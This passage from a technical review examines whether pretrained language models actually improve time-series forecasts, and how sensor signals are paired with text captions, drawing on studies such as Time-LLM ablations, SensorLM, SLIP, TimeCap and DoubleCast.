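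With a tenth of the training data, a setting where pretraining might matter more, CALF did worse than its version without GPT-2 in 12 of 14 comparisons. Time-LLM, based on its published errors, did better in 7, worse in 6 and tied in one.

The team also shuffled the input readings to test whether language models make forecasters more sensitive to order. On hourly data from an electrical transformer (ETTh1), errors rose by 50% to 62% in the original methods and by 50% to 69% in the ablations. The difference was larger on illness data, where Time-LLM's error rose by 99% and those of its ablations by 73% to 77%.

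### A linear layer in its place

Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with a fourth method, S2IP, and with more replacements for the language model, including a single linear layer. In their results table, the linear layer had the lowest MSE in 10 of 32 combinations of method and dataset. This was more than any of the other five versions, but not the "majority of forecasting tasks" that they claim in the text. The language model was best in 4.

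The claim holds for a direct comparison. The linear layer had a lower MSE than the language model in 23 of the 32 cases and a higher one in 7. In 16 of the 23, the difference was less than 3%.

One direct test of pretraining gave GPT-2 or Llama random weights and trained only the normalisation layers. The randomly initialised model had the lower mean squared error in 16 of 32 cases and the pretrained model in 15, with one tie.

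One-Fits-All's results on a related task, filling in missing readings, show why architecture and pretraining need separate tests. On ETTh1, its MSE was 0.068 with pretrained GPT-2 weights, 0.067 with random weights and 0.134 without GPT-2. The transformer layers halved the error, but pretraining them on text did not reduce it further.

Zheng and colleagues also argue that language models capture dependence over time less well than simple layers, because the language models' forecasting errors are more strongly correlated from one step to the next. They measure this correlation with the Durbin–Watson statistic, which is about 2 for independent errors and close to 0 for strongly correlated ones. On ETTh1 it was 0.321 with GPT-2, 0.338 with the linear layer and 0.333 with neither. These values imply correlations of about 0.84, 0.83 and 0.83, so the difference is negligible.

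### Training across many datasets

*Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting* (Qiu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) objects that these tests are too small. The earlier studies trained a forecaster on one dataset and tested it on later readings from the same dataset. A pretrained model should be most useful for varied and unfamiliar data, which these tests leave out.

They therefore trained each forecaster on 55 datasets at once. They tested it on held-out parts of 10 of these and on 7 datasets not used in training. The whole collection contains 8 billion readings. Each input was 512 readings split into 16 patches, and the forecasts covered the next 96 to 720 readings.

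The language model is GPT-2, used in two designs. In one, it stays frozen, and the patches first attend to the principal directions of the word embeddings, much as in TSAlign. In the other, the patches skip this step, and GPT-2 trains along with the other layers. In both, a text prompt describes the dataset and gives the minimum, maximum and median of the input.

| Design | GPT-2 weights | Lowest error, familiar datasets | Lowest error, unseen datasets | Average MSE, familiar | Average MSE, unseen |
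|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned first, GPT-2 frozen | Pretrained | 6 of 10 | 6 of 7 | 0.471 | 0.524 |
| | Random | 0 | 0 | 0.575 | 0.820 |
| | No GPT-2 | 4 | 1 | 0.493 | 0.761 |
| GPT-2 trained | Pretrained | 7 of 10 | 5 of 7 | 0.491 | 0.548 |
| | Random | 2 | 2 | 0.543 | 0.609 |
| | No GPT-2 | 1 | 0 | 0.577 | 0.694 |

With the frozen design, the pretrained version had a lower average MSE than the version without GPT-2, by 4% on familiar datasets and 31% on unseen ones. This is the best evidence that a language model can improve forecasts, but the 31% needs some qualification.

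Two datasets, on share prices and wind power, account for about 94% of the difference. On the other five, the average MSE was 0.383 with GPT-2 and 0.405 without it, an improvement of 5%. The share-price dataset also has only 1,244 time points. Testing the longest forecasts takes 512 readings of input and 720 of output, which leaves 13 possible starting points. The study used one fixed random seed, so we can't tell how much the smaller differences would vary between training runs.

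Removing the text prompt raised the frozen version's MSE on unseen datasets from 0.524 to 0.673, eliminating nearly two thirds of its advantage over the version without GPT-2. The prompt includes information about scale that normalisation removes from the patches. A forecaster could receive the prompt's three numbers without a language model, but the study doesn't test this.

GPT-2 is also a small model from 2019. When Qiu and colleagues replaced it with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, the error on unseen datasets rose slightly in the frozen design and fell slightly in the trained one. Better language models therefore didn't reliably produce better forecasts, at least up to 1.7 billion parameters.

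### Frozen random weights as a weak baseline

In the frozen design, pretrained weights had a lower MSE than random ones on all 17 datasets. This is weaker evidence than 12 wins out of 17 against both alternatives, even though the count is higher.

Frozen random layers can make a forecaster worse, because the trained layers before them feed the series into arbitrary transformations that the output layer then has to undo. In this study, the version with frozen random weights had a higher MAE than the version without GPT-2 on every dataset. Pretrained weights can give better forecasts than random ones and still be worse than no GPT-2 at all. On ETTh1, the MSE was 0.471 with random weights, 0.447 with pretrained weights and 0.438 without GPT-2. The same order occurred on four other datasets.

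Tan and colleagues' test of CALF can mislead in the same way. When both versions were frozen, the pretrained weights beat the random ones in 14 of 16 comparisons. But when the random weights were trained, they did about as well as the pretrained and adapted ones.

The trained design allows a better comparison because the random weights can adapt to the series. Pretrained weights still did better on 12 of the 17 datasets. On the unseen datasets, adding a randomly initialized transformer lowered the average MSE from 0.694 to 0.609, and starting from pretrained weights lowered it further to 0.548. So about 58% of the gain came from adding a trainable transformer and the rest from pretraining.

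Qiu and colleagues also trained a router that sends each patch either through GPT-2 or around it. In the frozen design, it sent 65% to 84% of the patches from unseen datasets through pretrained GPT-2, but only 14% to 26% through one with random weights. On the four familiar datasets where removing GPT-2 had worked better, it sent at most 21% of patches through the pretrained model. The router's choices are an imperfect guide to whether GPT-2 helps, because it sent 78% of the patches from ZafNoo, a dataset on sap flow in plants, through GPT-2 even though removing GPT-2 gave better forecasts there.

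The team links the benefit to "shifting", a measure of how the typical values of a series change over time. Pretrained weights helped more when shifting was strong, in the real datasets and in artificial series where this property was varied separately. For stable series, the encoder and output layer were often enough.

### Sequence structure without meaning

If language pretraining improves forecasts, it may do so by supplying reusable sequential structure, as Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) propose in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*. Text contains repetitions, trends and long-range dependencies, and a model that learns to predict the next word develops internal directions for tracking them. Training on time series can then reuse these directions. They call this mechanism "geometric rather than semantic".

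Researchers trained Qwen3-0.6B to forecast readings, each rounded to one of 1,024 codes. These codes were assigned to the first entries in the model's vocabulary, regardless of the text those entries had represented. The model needed 6.8 times as many training steps to reach the same accuracy when it started from random weights instead of pretrained ones. Even with its pretrained layers frozen and only the input and output layers trained, the pretrained model had a 2.3-fold advantage over a randomly initialized model in which every layer was trained.

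The early training steps suggest why. The team measured whether different series changed the weights in the same direction. The series did so from the first step in the pretrained model. In the randomly initialized model, the directions were unrelated until somewhere between steps 64 and 256, and the error started to fall only then.

A second experiment looked for this structure before any training on time series:

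1. The researchers ran 1,920 passages of Wikipedia text through the frozen model.
2. A linear probe turned the internal vectors for each token into a single number, so each passage became a curve of 512 points.
3. They trained the probe to make every curve resemble some real series, with a penalty for producing the same shape again and again.
4. They matched each finished curve to the most similar of 10,000 real series.

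The curves matched 686 different series, compared with 54 when the model's weights were random and 4 when the input was random tokens. Both pretraining and meaningful text were therefore necessary for variety. The matches were loose. On new passages, the best match among thousands had an average MSE of 0.72, which is equivalent to a correlation of 0.64 for curves scaled to a variance of 1.

The team also used the text curves to forecast. They found the curve that best fitted the first half of a real series and used the second half of that curve as the prediction. The average MSE was 1.91, compared with 2.27 for repeating the last known value, but the text curve was better in only 37% of cases. The pretrained model evidently contains patterns that resemble time series, but this doesn't show that they make good forecasts without further training.

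Some of the model's internal features responded to both text and series. One was active for isolated spikes in a series and for accounts of naval battles that gave exact times. Another responded to gaps in the data and to placeholders for unknown words. In both cases, the text and the series have a similar pattern but different meanings.

Copying is a simple example of how a model can predict a sequence from its structure without using its meaning. Given "red, blue, green, red, blue", a model can predict "green" by finding the earlier "red, blue" and repeating what followed. The same procedure continues 3, 5, 9, 3, 5 with 9. It works on daily traffic or electricity use, and the model doesn't need to link the number 9 to the word "high" or a rising curve to the word "rising".

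Better forecasts from a pretrained model are therefore not evidence of semantic alignment, because they are also compatible with pseudo-alignment, in which the embeddings of time-series patches and words have the same average but do not correspond in meaning.

Roger and colleagues' model lost much of its language ability as its forecasts improved. It became worse at predicting text, and a measure of how many directions its text vectors occupied fell from about 165 to 25. This fits their account, because a forecaster that relied on the meaning of words should get worse as that knowledge fades. However, their evidence comes from one small model and one collection of series. The models that started with random weights eventually became competitive, so pretraining may save training time more than it improves the final forecasts.

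### Training on text and series together

In *Chronicle*, Quinlan, Levasseur and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 324 million parameters from scratch on both text and time series, instead of adapting an existing language model. The two kinds of data share all layers except those at the input and output. About 92% of training batches contained only text and 8% only series. A short second stage added some sequences that mixed the two.

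Learning from time series evidently didn't ruin the model's language ability. On 19 language tasks, it averaged 41.1% after the first stage and 40.6% after the second. Gemma 3 270M, a text-only model of similar size, also scored 40.6%, after training on about 40 times as much text. LFM2 350M, trained on even more text, scored 44.9%.

Chronicle's forecasts were weaker. On GIFT-Eval, a collection of 97 forecasting tasks, the researchers divided each error by that of a simple rule that repeats the value from the previous season. Chronicle scored 0.978 after the first stage, only 2% better than the rule, and 1.053 after the second, worse than the rule. It did better on a measure that scores a range of predicted values (0.690 and 0.754), but specialised forecasting models still scored better.

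Chronicle was more competitive at classification. A linear probe on its frozen layers scored 73.6% on 24 datasets, compared with 71.4% for Moirai-2, the best of three specialised models tested in the same way. Chronicle also led on a benchmark that pairs series with written reports.

Quinlan and colleagues attribute the weak forecasts to the small share of time series in training and to predicting one patch at a time, which lets errors build up. The specialist models differ from Chronicle in data, size and training method, so comparing them can't show whether text helped or hurt. Testing that would require a second Chronicle trained on the same series without the text.

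### Where the studies disagree

The papers' results conflict less on the standard benchmarks than their conclusions suggest. In Qiu and colleagues' frozen design, removing GPT-2 lowered the error on four datasets, all of them among the eight that both earlier studies used.

On the weather data, removing the language model made forecasts worse in most versions of all three studies. But when Tan and colleagues replaced the language model with a single attention layer, Time-LLM became more accurate than it was originally, and One-Fits-All stayed as accurate. These forecasters apparently needed some way to combine information across patches, and a small layer trained from scratch was enough.

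Other differences probably come from the training data. For exchange rates, removing the language model lowered the MSE of all three methods that Tan and colleagues tested. In the frozen design trained on 55 datasets, removing the language model raised the MSE from 0.332 to 0.385. A large pretrained model may help a forecaster that has to handle many kinds of series, but not one that handles only exchange rates.

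Qiu and colleagues also attribute the earlier negative results to the use of language models with most of their layers removed. This can't be the whole explanation, because Time-LLM used all 32 layers of Llama. When trained on the full data, it still didn't have the lowest average error across forecast lengths on any dataset in either earlier study.

Roger and colleagues expect pretraining to help most when training data is scarce, but CALF trained on a tenth of the data usually did better without GPT-2. Frozen random weights did about as well as pretrained ones in Zheng and colleagues' tests but much worse in Qiu and colleagues'. Zheng and colleagues trained the normalisation layers, while Qiu and colleagues froze everything, which may explain part of the difference.

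In their August 2026 survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues judge that the evidence doesn't yet establish that language models extrapolate numbers better than specialised forecasters. That is still a fair reading for familiar series, where a much smaller model usually does as well. Pretraining on text probably helps somewhat with unseen series, but a stricter test would compare it with pretraining the same transformer on artificial sequences that have repetitions and trends but no meaning.

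## Where paired signals and text come from

To learn to link a rising curve to the word "rising", a model needs signals paired with text about them. Such pairs are much scarcer for sensors than for images. A forecasting model can reuse sequence structure it learned from text without learning this link.

### Why sensor readings seldom come with captions

People often write something about the photographs they post online, so OpenAI could find enough images with text to train CLIP. A fitness watch records heart rate all day, but nobody writes a sentence about each hour. Adding the text later is also hard, because few people can tell from an acceleration trace whether someone was cooking or cleaning. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models*, note that this makes annotation costly and indirect.

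Medicine is a partial exception, because clinicians write reports on many of the recordings they order. Cai and colleagues' list of datasets includes heart traces with reports from 45,000 people, sleep recordings with reports from 27,000 and brain recordings with reports from 16,000.

The same curve can also mean different things. Suppose a series climbs from 60 to 120 over ten readings. In beats per minute it is a heart speeding up, and in kilometres per hour it could be a car joining a motorway. If the heart readings are a minute apart, the wearer may be starting a run, but if they are a day apart, the rise could be a sign of illness. A doctor would also be more concerned by the minute-by-minute rise if the wearer was asleep. Sensor position matters too. Regular peaks in acceleration suggest walking if the sensor is on the ankle, but on the wrist they could come from brushing teeth. A caption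 can describe the curve correctly but miss its meaning if it leaves out these facts.

### SensorLM

Nobody had written captions for watch data, so *SensorLM* (Zhang, Ayush and colleagues, 2025) generated them automatically. The data are 59.7 million hours of recordings from more than 103,000 people who wore Fitbit or Pixel watches. Each example covers one day and has 26 measurements per minute, derived from sensors for pulse, movement, skin conductance, skin temperature and altitude. Fixed sentence templates turn each day into captions at three levels.

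| Level | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Mean, maximum, minimum and standard deviation of each measurement | Heart rate averages 88.7 and peaks at 134.9 |
| Structural | Trends, spikes and drops that a program finds in the series | Heart rate falls from minute 680 to 960 |
| Semantic | Recognised activities, sleep periods and moods that the wearer logged | Outdoor cycling from minute 1,121 to 1,133 |

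The model has a sensor encoder, a text encoder and a decoder that writes text. Its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_{\mathrm{con}}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}}+\lambda_{\mathrm{cap}}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cap}}$$

with both weights *λ* set to 1. The first term is a contrastive loss like CLIP's, which matches each day with its caption. The second trains the decoder to write the caption from the sensor vectors, one token at a time. The main version uses structural and semantic captions.

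Like CLIP, SensorLM uses zero-shot classification, in its case to recognise activities. On 20 activities, Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.84 for SensorLM, compared with 0.51 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.50 for Gemma 3 27B. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. SensorLM's accuracy, averaged over the classes, was 31%, compared with 5% for guessing.

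The comparison favours SensorLM, because the two general models had no training on watch data and received only ten-minute averages. The test was also "zero-shot" only in a weak sense, since SensorLM saw no labelled examples for it but had trained on captions that named similar activities. In a stricter experiment, the team withheld nine activities from training. SensorLM did better on those that were similar to familiar ones, such as snowboarding, which resembles skiing.

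### Trend descriptions, flexible encoders and open captions

*SensorLLM* (Li, Deldari and colleagues, 2024) uses text that a program can generate from any motion sensor's data, such as how many seconds a signal spent rising. The model passes each segment through the encoder of Chronos, a forecasting model trained on time series, and a connector feeds the result to Llama 3 8B. Special tokens mark each segment's sensor channel. As in ChatTS, normalisation removes each segment's original scale.

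Five experts gave the model's descriptions of trends average scores of 3.1 to 4.7 out of 5 on five datasets, compared with 1.7 to 2.4 for GPT-4o's. In a second stage, Li and colleagues trained the model to classify activities. Its F1 score averaged 75.3 over the five datasets, and 65.2 when they skipped the first stage, which taught it to describe trends. However, skipping that stage also removed most of the training, since it adjusts 536 million parameters and the second stage only 10.5 million. The descriptions may therefore not account for the whole gain.

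*Learning Transferable Sensor Models via Language-Informed Pretraining* (Chen, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) introduces SLIP to address a limitation of SensorLM, which accepts only one fixed set of measurements at one reading per minute. SLIP learned from 600,000 pairs of series and captions from fields such as health, energy and transport. Its encoder accepts any number of channels and learns its weights for patches of 16 readings. For a longer or more frequently sampled signal, it resizes these weights to fit larger patches. For example, a 30-second brain recording with 100 readings per second would take 188 patches of 16 readings but only 47 patches of 64.

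Fixing the patch size at 16 lowered SLIP's average accuracy by 3.0 points with a linear probe and by 4.6 points in zero-shot tests. Flexible patches let one model process many kinds of signal, but they don't by themselves indicate what a channel measures or where the sensor is placed.

SensorLM's data and captions are not public. *TIMECAP* (Rosenblattl, Gurbanova and colleagues, 2026) presents an open alternative, a program that writes captions by fixed rules without a language model. Anyone with the signals can regenerate the same text and trace each sentence to the rule that produced it. The team applied TimeCap to 19 channels of iPhone and Apple Watch data and got 7,005,763 captions for 2,081 people. TimeCap covers SensorLM's three caption levels and also writes captions that combine channels, for example by adding heart rate, steps and distance to the caption for a recorded walk.

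Fixed rules can still produce misleading captions. Rosenblattl and colleagues acknowledge that TimeCap may describe missing data as an event. For example, if someone takes off a watch and the software fills the gap with zeros, the caption could describe a sharp drop.

### Captions computed from the signal

A model can match a heart-rate series to the caption "mean 72, rising" by calculating a mean and a slope. The calculation doesn't depend on what the numbers measure, so it would also work for humidity in a greenhouse. Statistical and structural captions are circular in this sense, because they only restate what is already in the readings. A model grounds a caption only if it links the words to what the signal means for the person wearing the sensor.

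The best evidence on this point comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained SensorLM on different combinations of captions. The table shows the AUROC for recognising activities.

| Captions used in training | Zero-shot | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Structural | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Statistical and structural | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Semantic | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Semantic and structural | 0.84 | 0.94 |
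| All three | 0.66 | 0.86 |

Without semantic captions, the model could not connect signals with the names of activities at all. This was almost inevitable, because a text encoder trained only on captions about means and trends cannot learn what "cycling" refers to. The sensor encoder still learned something from these captions, since its linear-probe scores of 0.76 to 0.79 are higher than the 0.72 of the best encoder the team trained without text. Adding structural captions to semantic ones also helped a lot, perhaps because they made the model focus on when changes occurred.

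Semantic captions are less circular, but they aren't always independent of the signal. A mood the wearer logs is new information, but the watch's software computes activity labels from the sensors, so a model trained on those labels partly learns to imitate that software.

High retrieval scores are weak evidence of grounding. Given a day of readings, SensorLM picked the right caption from about 40,000 candidates 96.1% of the time. But its captions contain the exact minutes when trends and activities start and end, so a model can identify most of them by their times. A linear probe predicted which wearers had high blood pressure with an AUROC of only 0.60. A day of watch data may not contain enough information for a much better prediction, so this low score doesn't prove a lack of grounding either.

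Some tests can separate matching from grounding better than others.

| Test | What success would show | Which models had it in their main experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Predict activities or illnesses with a trained classifier | The encoder keeps information that matters for the wearer | SensorLM, SensorLLM, SLIP |
| Name them without labelled examples | The model links the right words to the signal | SensorLM, SLIP, and the model trained on TimeCap for four illnesses |
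| Compare with training on captions from other recordings | The gain comes from what the captions say, not from extra training | None |
| Present the same curve with a different unit, rate or sensor position | The model takes into account what the numbers measure | None |

SLIP scored very differently on the first two tests. Over 11 datasets, a linear probe on its encoder averaged 77.1%, while matching signals directly with class names averaged 39.4%. On UCI-HAR, which has six activities, the scores were 86.3% and 27.6%, and guessing would give about 17%. The encoder separates the activities well, but the model often matches them with the wrong names. Chen and colleagues also point out that captions leave out fine details of waveforms, which would explain why SLIP did slightly worse than some models trained without text at identifying sleep stages and heart conditions.

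Li and colleagues came closest to testing a change of sensor position. They trained SensorLLM to describe trends on one dataset and to classify activities on another, with a different sensor position and sampling rate. The F1 score changed by at most 0.4 points, which they take as a sign that the alignment generalises. But a rising trend is described the same way wherever the sensor is worn, so the descriptions contain little that could fail to transfer. The model also learned to classify on the second dataset, where it could have learned anything specific to the new position.

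TimeCap provides the best argument that circular captions are still useful. Rosenblattl and colleagues trained OpenTSLM to predict facts about people from a week of data, with and without captions. On four illnesses that the model had not been trained to predict, the captions raised the average AUROC from 0.61 to 0.66 with a 1-billion-parameter language model and from 0.62 to 0.63 with a 3-billion-parameter one. Structural captions alone raised the smaller model's score to 0.65, although they do not mention health.

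A model trained to describe trends must represent them in a form its language model can use. The language model may then draw on what it learned from text, such as that people with heart disease tend to be less active. If so, circular captions teach the model to detect trends in the signal, while its knowledge of what those trends mean comes from text. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because the comparison of caption types used only one training run per type and the model with captions also had more training material. Training on captions swapped between people would show whether the captions' content matters.

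### Text that adds information to a forecast

Text can also contain something that the readings don't, such as a planned road closure. Zheng, Marcotte and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Modality Gap in Context-Aided Forecasting*, call a text *x* useful if it lowers the expected error of a forecast:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z^*}\bigl[\mathcal{L}(p(\cdot\mid z,x),z^*)\bigr]<\mathbb{E}_{z^*}\bigl[\mathcal{L}(p(\cdot\mid z),z^*)\bigr]$$

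Here *z* contains the past readings, *z*\* contains the actual future readings, *p* is the forecast as a probability distribution, and 𝓛 measures the forecast's error. The paper's title uses "modality gap" in yet another sense, for the finding that forecasters given both text and numbers often do no better than those given only numbers.

Under this definition, a caption computed from past readings does not help an ideal forecaster, because *p*(· | *z*, *x*) equals *p*(· | *z*) when *z* determines *x*. Real forecasters can still benefit if their processing loses information, as normalisation did in Qiu and colleagues' forecaster.

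The team measures error with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

where *y* is the true value and *X* and *X′* are independent draws from the forecast. Suppose a forecast gives equal chances to 10 and 20, and the true value is 20. The average distance to the truth is 5 and the average distance between two draws is also 5, so the score is 2.5. If a text about a coming heat wave changes the forecast to equal chances of 18 and 20, the score falls to 0.5.

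### How CAF-7M pairs series with useful text

Real news or reports that match a series are hard to find, and their value for the forecast is usually unknown. Zheng and colleagues therefore had a language model write the text for CAF-7M, a collection based on 65 real datasets:

1. They cut each series into windows with a history of up to 512 readings and a future of up to 64.
2. Llama 3.3 70B received the history, the future and a description of the dataset. It wrote a plausible background or event that would help to predict the future, such as a heat wave that doubles electricity use. The instructions told it to describe changes in relative terms instead of giving exact values.
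3. For the test set, GPT-5.2 checked that the text named the variable and described a relevant event.
4. GPT-5.2 then forecast each window with and without the text. The team kept the window only if the text lowered the CRPS.

This produced 7.4 million training windows and 904 verified test windows. The team skipped the last two steps for the training windows because of the cost. The test windows come from datasets outside the training set, and the team labels 490 of them hard and 414 easy, based on how well Chronos forecast them without text.

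### DoubleCast with correct, missing and swapped context

To test whether a model can learn from this collection, the team built DoubleCast. It combines Chronos with Qwen3-14B, a language model that encodes the text. Each block of the Chronos decoder already uses cross-attention to read the history, and DoubleCast adds a second cross-attention layer that reads the text:

$$h_1=h_0+\mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(h_0),\,\mathrm{history}),\qquad h_2=h_1+\mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(h_1),\,\mathrm{text})$$

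Flamingo's design is similar, but the roles are reversed and a language model reads image vectors. In DoubleCast, the series never enters the language model, so the series vectors don't have to resemble word embeddings. Training changes only the new layers and the feed-forward networks in the decoder.

The team then tested DoubleCast with the correct text, with no text and with text from another window. The table shows the CRPS divided by the average size of the true values; lower is better. The figures for missing and swapped text were calculated from the percentage changes in the paper.

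| Forecaster | All | Hard | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos | 0.278 | 0.304 | 0.247 |
| DoubleCast, correct text | 0.231 | 0.251 | 0.204 |
| DoubleCast, no text | 0.273 | 0.306 | 0.227 |
| DoubleCast, swapped text | 0.292 | 0.314 | 0.256 |
| GPT-5.2, correct text | 0.217 | 0.212 | 0.223 |

(The paper's table has a minus sign before the 18.3% change for all windows without text, but its discussion and the other two columns show that the error rose.)

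On hard windows, DoubleCast without text was no better than Chronos, so the whole improvement came from the text. On easy windows, nearly half of the improvement remained without text and probably came from the additional training. Swapped text gave worse results than no text in every column, which shows that DoubleCast responds to the content of the text. The sensor captioning papers lack this kind of control.

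Good text doesn't help a model that can't use it. Time-LLM, trained on the same data, had an error of 0.501 with the correct text, and removing the text lowered the error by 8%.

### Limits of generated context and the test on real data

The most serious limitation is that the writer of each text could see the future values the model had to predict. A text that says electricity use will double between noon and two o'clock gives away part of the answer, even without exact values. Someone making a real forecast might have a weather report that is vague, late or wrong. Zheng and colleagues accept this and present their results as a test of whether models can use such text at all, not as an estimate of the benefit in practice.

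Verification covers only about one window in 8,000, and it is noisy. A text that makes no difference to the forecasts would pass about half the time, because two sets of random forecasts rarely score exactly the same. The team repeated the check on 200 hard windows with three other language models, which agreed with GPT-5.2 on only 43.5% to 54.0% of them. Agreement would be 50% if each model accepted half the windows at random.

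The verified windows are still useful as a group. The accepted texts improved the average forecasts of every language model the team tried, while the rejected ones made them worse. DoubleCast, which played no part in the selection, also improved. "Verified" therefore describes the average quality of the test set better than the quality of any single text.

DoubleCast, trained only on CAF-7M, was tested on real series from the benchmark that ChatTime's developers built, to address doubts about artificial text. Its error was 1.0% to 4.7% lower than Chronos's in all eight settings for traffic and electricity use, but 23% to 38% higher in all four settings for solar power. The solar forecasts cover 96 steps, more than the 64 DoubleCast had trained on, so it had to forecast in two parts and read the same text twice.

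After further training on the benchmark, DoubleCast beat Chronos in 11 of the 12 settings. Chronos had no such training, so some of DoubleCast's advantage may come from familiarity with the data. The team also didn't repeat the test with missing or swapped text here, so it's unclear how much the text contributed.

Results are similar on Time-MMD, which pairs series from nine fields with real reports. DoubleCast had a lower absolute error than Chronos in three fields without further training and in seven with it, but several forecasters that use only numbers ranked higher overall. What DoubleCast learned from artificial text seems to carry over to real series, but the gains without further training are small and limited to some kinds of data.
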